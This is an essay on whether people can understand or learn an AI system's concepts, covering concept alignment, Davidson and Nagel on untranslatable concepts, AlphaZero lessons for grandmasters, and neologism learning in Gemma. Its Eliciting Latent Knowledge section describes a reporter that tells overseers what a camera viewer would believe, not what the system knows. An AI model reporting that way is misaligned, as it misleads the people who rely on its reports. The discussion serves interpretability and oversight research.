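People can come to understand concepts they lack, as they did with zero, so a machine doesn't have to share all of our concepts for us to understand it. Views differ on how much it does have to share. On the strictest view, it must have the same concepts as we do. A looser view allows different concepts if we can translate them into ours, as we can restate "niece" as "the daughter of a brother or sister". The loosest asks only that we can learn the machine's concepts, perhaps from examples, as people learn to recognise a painter's style that they couldn't define. Each requirement calls for different evidence:

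| Requirement | Evidence that a machine meets it |
|---|---|
| It has the same concepts as people | It groups things as people do, even in rare and strange cases, and changing its representation changes its answers as the human concept would predict |
| Its concepts translate into human ones | Someone who has only read the translation can predict when the representation will be active and what changing it will do |
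| People can learn its concepts | After practice, people apply the concept correctly to new cases, whether or not they can put it into words |

The similarity scores in the previous section are mostly relevant to the first requirement. They are weak evidence even for that, because most of the cases they average are ordinary.

### Do machines need the same concepts as people?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems must understand the world through the concepts people use before anyone can give them human values. In one of their examples, from child psychology, an adult pours the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one while a young child watches. The child still believes the tall glass has more juice, because young children have no concept of volume. The adult and the child may both want to share the juice fairly, but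 they will disagree about which division is fair.

Even Rane and colleagues ask only that a machine's concepts agree with ours about as much as people's concepts normally agree with one another. Two people can talk about apples even if one pictures a red, sweet apple and the other a green, tart one. People's concepts of love and democracy differ much more. Psychologists could measure this agreement one concept at a time.

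A year earlier, the team had put the argument about values into mathematical form in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). They considered a program that watches what people do and infers what they value. Suppose Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that Alice doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. A program that assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

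The remedy is to infer Alice's values and her view of the city together:

*P(values, view | path) ∝ P(path | values, view) × P(values, view)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the program starts by assuming that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. That gives four combinations, each with a probability of 1/4. Her walk to the fast-food restaurant rules out only one of them, in which she prefers the bakery and knows the way in. She prefers fast food in two of the remaining three, so the program should put the probability at 2/3 instead of treating it as certain. If Alice later passes a bakery with an open door and goes in, the program can work out the rest.

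Rane and colleagues tested this with mazes in which some blocks had a paler square that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but did not understand the pale squares, so it reached the pink goal in only one maze out of three. The standard program inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The program that also inferred how the walker understood the maze correctly identified pink, as did 70 of the 100 people who watched the same routes. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99 of the 100 people were right.

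The experiment supports a weaker requirement than shared concepts. The standard program represented the pale squares, but it went wrong because it treated the walker as knowing about them too. It needed a model of the walker's concepts, which it could have had while keeping its own. Alice's case may not involve a missing concept, since she knows what an unlocked door is and only lacks a fact about this one. The same goes for another of Rane and colleagues' examples, a driver who changes lanes because he hasn't seen the car in his blind spot. The juice example is a clearer case of a missing concept, and there too the adult understands the child's mistake without making it.

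### Concepts that only look shared

A machine can use a human word correctly most of the time without having the human concept. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the background. Its builders had chosen the training pictures to produce this mistake. Suppose 95 of 100 wolf photographs show snow and only 5 of 100 dog photographs do. A program that detects only snow will label 95% of the pictures correctly, but it will get every wolf on grass wrong, and testing it on thousands more pictures of the same kind would not lower its score.

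The "sentiment neuron" raises a similar doubt. Hewitt and colleagues describe it as matching human judgments reasonably well on a standard set of labelled sentences. That doesn't tell us how it would respond to sarcasm, or to a warm review of a bleak film. They add that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, so they accept partial matches too readily. They also argue that if anyone had found the human concept of safety inside a model, the teams who train models to be safe would already be using it. This argument is suggestive at best, since a model could have the concept and it could still be hard to use for training.

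The mismatch matters most in unusual cases because ordinary ones do little to reveal it. Training and testing both reward a machine for agreeing with people on common examples, but many different concepts give the same answers on those and differ on unusual ones, such as the wolf in summer. Rane and colleagues cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They blame the death on the system having no concept of people crossing anywhere but at a crosswalk.

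The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a deeper form of this problem. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and all of these fit whatever the linguist observes. Researchers who study a network have some advantages over the linguist, because they can make up strange inputs and can change a representation to see what happens. These methods can distinguish "wolf" from "snow", since some pictures show one without the other. They can't distinguish meanings that fit every possible case equally well, but a difference of that kind wouldn't lead to a wrong answer.

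### Finding a diamond in a machine's model

Often people need to know only whether a machine's model of the world includes the things they care about, and where in that model those things are represented. Finding this out is known as ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a person or a machine treats as existing. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu discussed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center.

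The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to do this it builds a detailed model of what is happening inside. People want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. But the system may not represent diamonds as such. It might instead track atoms, or something that has no human name.

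The obvious approach is to train a second program, called a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions about it. People would supply the right answers in cases they understand. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the system knows into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that answer:

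| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes, it's there | Yes, it's there |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes, it's there |

The two differ only when the people are wrong, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases because they don't know they are wrong. Christiano and colleagues considered many methods of training the reporter and found a way each could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their results don't show that simpler methods usually fail.

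People need less overlap in this example because a guard who wants to know about the diamond can ignore everything else in the machine's model. If Wentworth is right that most minds form concepts of ordinary physical objects, the machine's concept of the diamond should be fairly easy to find. A concept like "the customer understood the contract" could be much harder to find.

### Could a set of concepts be untranslatable?

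In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson gives the classic argument that we can't make sense of the idea of a largely true language that nobody could translate into ours.

Part of his argument is about how we interpret anyone. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Either the friend has mistaken one kind of two-masted boat for another, or he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. If he can see the boat clearly, he probably just uses the word differently. To work out what his words mean, we have to assume something about what he believes, because we can't work out his beliefs without already knowing what his words mean.

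When we first interpret a complete stranger, we don't know what they believe or what their words mean, so we have to start by assuming that most of what they say is true. Davidson calls this charity and thinks we have no choice about it. Each sentence we interpret then adds to the beliefs and concepts we share with them. If we could interpret nothing they said, we would have no good reason to think they were speaking at all.

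Davidson considers and rejects two ways to define a set of concepts without mentioning translation. The first is that concepts organise the world. He replies that organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and that we can largely translate a language that picks out the same objects as ours. The second is that concepts fit the evidence, which he argues is no different from being true if it means fitting all possible evidence. The best account of truth he knows of, by the logician Alfred Tarski, states when a foreign sentence is true by giving its translation. He therefore sees no way to call a language true while saying that we can't translate it.

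Davidson also considers whether we could reach an untranslatable language in small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. We would then have to ask how we know the Saturnians are translating. They seem to tell us so, but we might have misunderstood them.

He accepts that translation can fail in places, since we can notice a local failure when the rest works. Even then, he says, we never have to conclude that the other speaker has a different concept rather than a different belief. Alice's unlocked building is an example.

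Davidson's argument applies less well to the inside of a neural network. It depends on the idea that we could not recognise something as a language without translating it. But a network's activations are not sentences that anyone holds true, and researchers can show that a representation matters without knowing what it means. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a representation, which means finding it reliably and changing it with predictable effects, from interpreting it, which means saying in human terms what distinction it makes. Researchers could therefore have evidence of an untranslatable concept in a network, even if Davidson is right that they could not recognise an untranslatable language.

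### Truths that people could never conceive

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may contain things we could never conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the reasoning. Someone who permanently has the mental age of a nine-year-old can't understand some truths that other adults can. There could be beings as far above us as we are above that person, and they might understand truths that we can't. Nagel regarded the opposite view as a form of idealism because it limits what exists to what we can think about, and he cited Davidson as someone who held it.

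Edward finds the reply unconvincing. The comparison explains why it seems natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp, but Nagel doesn't address philosophers' reasons for rejecting that belief. Edward also denies that Davidson was an idealist. Davidson and Nagel can both be right about a good deal, because they are answering different questions. There could be truths that no person can grasp, even if we could never recognise a language as expressing them.

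The philosopher Matti Eklund offers a more recent defence of alien languages. He imagines an explorer who returns from a distant community and says that its language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. She taught the inhabitants our language, in the sense that they learned when to say which sentence. But they could not believe that our sentences were ever true, because they found it incredible that reality could contain objects, properties and relations.

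Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, calls one language alien to another if it has extra kinds of structure, such as new categories of word or new ways of combining words. A language that only added names for unfamiliar animals would not count. His case that such languages are possible is short. He thinks it would be a miracle if every possible language were like those we already know, according to *Alien Structure*, a review of his 2024 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

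This puts the burden of proof on those who think that human languages cover everything, but it doesn't show that any actual language is alien. Davidson could also object that the explorer must have interpreted much of what her hosts said to report that they were incredulous about objects and properties. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund extends the discussion to AI systems, which he thinks may be very different language users from us. Today's language models seem a poor example, at least in what they write, because they learned from human text, but their internal representations are a better place to look.

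### Alien concepts and Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat Kim's two circles as sets, *C_M* for the machine's concepts and *C_H* for the person's, so *C_M \ C_H* contains the concepts that only the machine has. A person could acquire some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest are the alien concepts, *C_A*:

*C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H*

If a network relied mostly on alien concepts, nobody could explain how it worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think that research on the inner workings of networks rests on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided its explanations are not of a fundamentally more complex class than ours. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. They offer both as conjectures, without arguing that either is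 true. The strong form has little content until someone defines the classes of complexity, which they leave to others.

The strong form is based on an idea from computer science. One general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps, likewise, any mind above a certain threshold can understand whatever another can, given enough time, notes and other aids. But a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in AlphaFold and arrive at the correct protein shape without learning anything about why it was correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that researchers already know every weight in the networks they study, and that this has not enabled them to understand what the networks do.

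The weak form is easier to believe, but it may not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean most of the variation in a network's behaviour. An explanation that covered 95% of the variation could still leave out the rare cases where a human concept and its machine counterpart differ.

It is also hard to prove that a concept is alien, because a failure to translate it may mean only that nobody has tried the right approach. Pierucci and colleagues propose a more practical target, which they call a xeno-representation. It must turn up reliably, changing it must affect the model's behaviour, and attempts to label it must keep giving weak or conflicting results. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Something overturned an expectation"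 roughly describes all three, but the model might be using a more exact similarity that people have no word for.

That example is hypothetical, and Pierucci and colleagues don't present a confirmed case. They compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Networks could represent things in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts. This is surely in part because they mostly look for familiar concepts, as they did in AlphaFold's relatives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise states that concepts that matter to a model but don't match human categories are underexplored. Another reason may be that language models have mostly human concepts because they learned from human writing. We can't tell how much each reason explains until more researchers search without starting from a list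 of human concepts.

### Impossible to grasp, or too long?

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a network has more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. For example, 100 units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Every way of dividing those states into two groups is a possible distinction. There are so many that most would take more than 10²⁹ characters to describe, even in the most efficient code that uses only letters and spaces.

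The argument shows that indescribable distinctions exist, but almost all of them are arbitrary and would be useless to any network. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave open whether trained networks use any of them. The example is still helpful because nothing in it is mysterious. Anyone can understand "on" and "off", and a complete list of states would describe any of these distinctions perfectly, but the list would be too long for anyone to read.

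In Edward's more everyday example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, but when the players try to explain how, the child can't follow, even with demonstrations on the board. The child has every concept the explanation needs, such as king and move, but there is too much to keep track of. If the losing side has ten possible replies each time, a complete proof of mate in four covers 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, lines of play, and a proof of mate in eight covers ten million.

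Edward uses the case against Nagel, who tends to treat a truth we can't understand as one that needs a concept we can't acquire. The difference between a concept we can't acquire and a description that is too long matters at least as much for AI. Better teaching won't help with a machine concept that people truly cannot grasp, but if the description is only too long, a shorter one, a diagram or a new concept that sums up many steps might help a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language could perhaps describe any machine concept at length, but they compare this to describing a house every time because we lacked the word.

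Nearly all the difficulties researchers have met come from concepts that are numerous or unfamiliar but still understandable. ESMFold's predictions depend on thousands of features at once, most of which have ordinary biological names. The spirals that language models use to add numbers looked strange at first, but school trigonometry explains them. No one has shown that a network contains a concept people can't grasp, and it isn't clear that anyone could show this.

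### When an explanation runs out of time

Explanations can also fail because the explainer runs out of time before finding an idea the listener already knows. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explanation as a path through a network of the explainer's ideas, where lines connect ideas that fit together. To explain a new idea, the explainer has to find one the listener already knows and follow the lines from there to the new one. In the model, both sides are honest, want the explanation to succeed, and communicate perfectly, but the explainer doesn't know in advance which ideas the listener shares.

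Here is a small case, adapted from one of their examples. A program has flagged a patient as high-risk using a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. An engineer has to explain this to a doctor. The engineer's ideas form two branches:

*the diagnosis – bootstrap sampling – out-of-bag error*

*the diagnosis – ensemble methods – second opinions*

The doctor knows about second opinions but none of the other concepts. Suppose the consultation allows three attempts at an explanation. If the engineer starts with ensemble methods, the second attempt reaches second opinions, and the doctor can see that the program is like a large panel of colleagues. If the engineer starts with bootstrap sampling, the second attempt is out-of-bag error and the third goes back to ensemble methods, so time runs out one step short of second opinions.

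Truong and colleagues do most of their mathematics for an easier case, in which every idea connects directly to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order. If the explainer has *N_R* ideas, including the one to explain, and the listener shares *N_K* of them, the average number of attempts is

*E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)*

This is 5/2, or 2.5, for the engineer and the doctor. It is about 27 for an explainer with 300 ideas and a listener who shares ten of them, and about 273 if the explainer has 3,000 ideas and the same ten are shared. Truong and colleagues conclude that greater expertise can make a person or a machine worse at explaining.

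It can also be rational to give up too early. Suppose the doctor thinks they are equally likely to share none, one, two, three or all of the engineer's four other ideas. The first attempt then has a 1/2 chance of success. Each failure suggests that they share fewer ideas, so the chance falls to 1/3 for the second attempt and 1/4 for the third. (Truong and colleagues print a lower figure for the second attempt, but their own updating rule gives 1/3.) If a successful explanation is worth 10 points to the doctor and each attempt uses up 3 points of effort, the expected gain before subtracting effort falls from 5 to 3.3 and then to 2.5, so the doctor should stop after two failures. If they actually share one of the four ideas, and the ideas are tried in random order, the doctor will stop too soon half the time.

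People who are confident that they have something in common keep trying longer. In the model, the expected gain from another attempt can rise at first, because each failure leaves fewer wrong ideas to try.

The claim that explanation gets harder as machines learn more depends on the overlap staying the same size while the machine's knowledge grows. If people always shared a tenth of the machine's ideas, the average number of attempts would stay close to ten, however much the machine knew. The model also has the explainer pick ideas blindly, whereas a good teacher asks what the student already knows, and a language model can do the same. On the other hand, Truong and colleagues assume that the listener will accept a path of any length, which Edward's chess-playing child could not do. The model shows that shared knowledge doesn't guarantee a successful explanation, but it doesn't establish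 that trust without explanation is inevitable.

### What learning a machine's concept would involve

Learning a concept doesn't always require a translation. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a warm, cosy and often sociable feeling that English has no single word for. A visitor to the Netherlands can learn to use the word well from examples, without a definition. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that maps molecules by smell. English has few words for smells, but people could probably also learn what a region of the map stands for by sniffing samples from it.

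This method works only with examples that people can perceive. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors responds over time. A network trained on those signals might group them in ways that match nothing in human experience. People could still learn to recognise the groups from graphs of the signals, much as doctors learn to read an electrocardiogram, but they would need to find a display that made the pattern visible.

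Whether people can learn a concept also depends on their background and how much time they have. Edward explains that Nagel distinguishes what someone can conceive now from what they could come to conceive. A person who has never seen snow may not be able to think about it today, but could after spending a winter somewhere it snows. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess ideas had spent their lives studying chess, and a beginner would probably have learned much less from those ideas.

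Learnability is the most reasonable of the three requirements. Requiring identical concepts or translation is too strict, because even two people rarely have identical concepts, and people often understand things they can't translate. But a person can learn a machine's concepts one at a time and still not understand the machine. At one hour each, the 8,567 features that Liu and colleagues labelled in ESMFold would take a full-time student more than four years to learn, and the student would still have to find out how they work together. For most purposes, people will have to choose which of a machine's concepts are worth learning, like the guard who asks only about the diamond.

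## Can people be taught a machine's concepts?

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. In December 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a strong chess player, said it played in an "almost alien" way. MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero’s “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* (2017) mentions a game in which the program offered a bishop and its queen to get a better position. Hassabis hoped people could adopt such ideas in their own play.

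### Familiar concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses the network to look ahead along many lines of play before choosing a move.

McGrath and colleagues looked in the network for concepts that people already had. They took positions from 100,000 human games and trained probes on the network to predict measures from Stockfish, a chess program with human ideas such as king safety written into its code. They added 116 concepts of their own. They trained a separate probe for every layer at every stage of training, so they could see when and where each concept appeared. Many probes did badly until about step 32,000 of the million in training, then improved quickly.

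AlphaZero also came to value the pieces much as people do. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its estimate of who would win using only the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights that gave the best predictions were close to the piece values that beginners learn.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, then studied games between versions of the program from different stages of training, before seeing the other results. He thought the earliest version misjudged the value of the pieces, and that later ones differed mainly in how well they understood king safety. The probes had shown the same order, with the value of pieces first and king safety later.

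The match with human concepts was incomplete, however. As AlphaZero got stronger, its representations first grew closer to Stockfish's measure of threats and then moved away from it. Most probes also stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing things not on the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

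### Finding an idea that has no name

Schut and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, started from the moves AlphaZero chose rather than probing for named concepts. In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king, and most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to White's first row, as the first step in moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, though it looks too slow.

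AlphaZero's search had compared this plan with others and rejected them. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates the chosen line of play from a rejected one. If *zₜ⁺* is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and *zₜ⁻* is the list after *t* moves of the rejected line, they look for the list of numbers *v* that makes

*|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|*

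as small as possible, on the condition that

*v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻* for every *t* up to the end of the line.

The condition means that the position must score at least as high on the concept at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. Keeping the total small forces most entries of *v* to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. (In practice the chosen line has to win by some margin, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.)

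Suppose the network represented each position with only three numbers. After one move, the chosen line gives (3, 1, 2) and the rejected line gives (1, 1, 2). After two moves, they give (4, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 2). The first number is higher for the chosen line both times, so *v* can have all its weight on that number and zero on the other two.

With thousands of numbers, many directions could separate two lines by chance, so Schut and colleagues added more rejected lines, including some that branch off from the chosen line a move or two later. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. If the point of a plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

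The researchers also had to choose which part of the network to examine. In layer 19, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. For the raw board positions, the counts were nearly equal (728 and 730). AlphaZero's games therefore seem to contain something that human games lack, at least as the network represents them.

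### Teachable and new

Most of the directions found this way were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Any concept that explained the disagreement was probably one AlphaZero had learned late in training.

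The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the team found more positions, which they call prototypes, where the direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of these prototypes. They trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of them and tested it on the rest.

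Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes taught the concept as well as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter compared the concept with human play. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild *v* by combining *k* basic patterns from grandmasters' games, then did the same with *k* patterns from AlphaZero's games:

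*novelty = (error using human patterns) − (error using AlphaZero's patterns)*

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every *k* they tried. That removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter shows that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. A grandmaster might still have had the idea but played it too rarely for the filter to detect.

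### A lesson for four grandmasters

The students in the main experiment were four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do alone.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuation, and in the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The team never named or explained a concept, or told the players which puzzles belonged together. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the players worked at home, with two hours each for the first and third phases and one hour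 for the second. The right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The earlier version gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player seems to count the lesson puzzles twice, so each player saw 24 to 32 different ones.

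One puzzle comes from a concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned. The grandmaster brings White's bishop into play on a good central square, as the usual principles recommend. AlphaZero instead moves it two squares further along the same diagonal. Black then chases it away with a pawn, and the bishop goes back to the square the grandmaster chose.

This move is useful, though it looks wasted, because Black's pawn can't go back and its advance has weakened the shelter around the black king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, which players normally count as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White then stands better, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

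In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two after it. Schut and colleagues describe the idea the puzzles share as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice, though they warn that their descriptions may miss part of it.

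After the lesson, the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. For one concept, a player had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that overthinking may have affected some results. A player who has just seen a series of surprising solutions may well reject a natural move even when it is right.

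### What the scores can support

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. That is a large improvement, but four people and 13 concepts are a small sample. Scores stayed the same on three concepts and rose on eight of the other ten. Ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too low. Given eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it can't be below about 0.3 if calculated across the concepts. The result may still be statistically significant, but by much less than the published figure implies.

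A bigger weakness is that the study had no control group. By the third phase the players knew the answers tended to be surprising, so they may simply have looked harder for odd moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for hidden ideas all the time. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in random positions, as they did with the student networks. Lessons on a single concept also improved those networks' play in random positions, so part of what the networks learned was general.

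The study also counts a move as correct only if AlphaZero chose it. This is reasonable when AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but some positions have more than one good move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks in a well-known opening. Two of them gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply that human experts consider equally good. The study ignored lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, which should have reduced this problem in the puzzles, but the players' scores still measure agreement with one program.

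Nobody asked the grandmasters to describe the concepts, and they could have learned them without being able to describe them. But two correct answers out of four is weak evidence that someone has learned a concept. The experiment makes it likely that top players gained something useful from an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, though it is much weaker evidence that they learned these 13 concepts in particular.

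A longer lesson might settle whether people can be taught a machine's concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, to learn why their first choice fails.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale. After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that no human had even touched the edge of the truth of Go, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone.

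*Computers and chess masters* summarises what happened next. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points, with the largest gains among younger players. Shin and colleagues found that players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The army players provide the control group that the chess study lacked, and their results make it likely that the programs caused the improvement.

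It is harder to tell whether the players learned concepts or copied moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero. Players could do this by memorising openings. But in a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that people's play also became more novel, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the same study found a remarkable increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021.

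A move that is new to human play may still be copied from a program. Better evidence of learning would be good moves in positions the player had never studied with a program, especially late in a game, when memorised sequences no longer help.

The Go players improved by playing through the programs' games and checking their own moves against the programs' evaluations, without anyone extracting concepts from a network. Chess players do this too, so Schut and colleagues' method is only worth using if it teaches more than the same number of hours with an ordinary chess program. Nobody has published a comparison of the two methods for grandmasters.

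### Making up words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from examples because they can see the board and play out the moves. For language models, Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words. Some would name a machine's concepts so that people could discuss them, and others would name human concepts so that people could tell a machine exactly what they want.

They think a useful word must be neither too precise nor too general. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys very little. They also think a complete map of a network's parts wouldn't be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but they still don't have a satisfactory understanding of how it works.

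Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open language model from Google, can use and explain a new word. A language model stores each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The team gave the new word a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single", and then adjusted only the new word's embedding.

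To teach the model a word for single-sentence answers, for example, they took 700 ordinary questions and added a request for an answer of the new kind. They paired each question with one-sentence answers written by a stronger model. In the simplest version, training looks for the embedding *e* that minimises the average of

*−log P(desired answer | question and new word, given e)*

so that the desired answers become as probable as possible. The team got better results from a version that also makes the desired answer more probable relative to the model's usual one.

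They measured success as the share of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples that the new word closed:

*share = (result with the word − usual result) / (training result − usual result)*

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening answers to about two sentences.

The team then asked Gemma what its new words meant. It could often describe them sensibly, although it had been trained only on examples of the behaviour, without definitions. It described the word for incorrect answers as referring to replies that showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

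Such descriptions can be false, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues replaced the new word with the description and checked whether it changed Gemma's behaviour in the same way. They tested both single words that Gemma offered as synonyms and longer descriptions. To get the longer ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn the replies into an instruction.

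| What the word asked for | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| A short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| A refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| A wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

A figure above 100% means the model went further than the training examples. The description for wrong answers called for replies made of random words or strings of characters, which probably explains why Gemma overshot. The result for "like" shows that a model can describe a word badly even when it uses the word well.

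These tests are stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, but they don't prove that Gemma can inspect its own representation of the word. Gemma's replies to the twelve questions may have been short, flattering or wrong, and Gemini could have described those traits. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

### "Give me a lack answer"

Some of Gemma's synonyms made no sense to the researchers but still worked. When they asked it for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of its replies was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it listed the main ingredients in one-word sentences and added "Repeat."

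The same phrase also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as another word, though the two seem unrelated to human readers. Both models come from Google, so the effect may be due to similar training rather than something all language models share.

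Other odd synonyms seem to reflect the embedding a word started from more than the behavior it was trained to produce. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for wrong answers started from the same embedding, and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The starting embedding can't fully explain "lack", because the word given that synonym started from "accurate".

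Machine-only synonyms are a small example of concepts that only look shared. Anyone who judged "lack" by how plausible it sounded, without testing its effects, would have rejected it.

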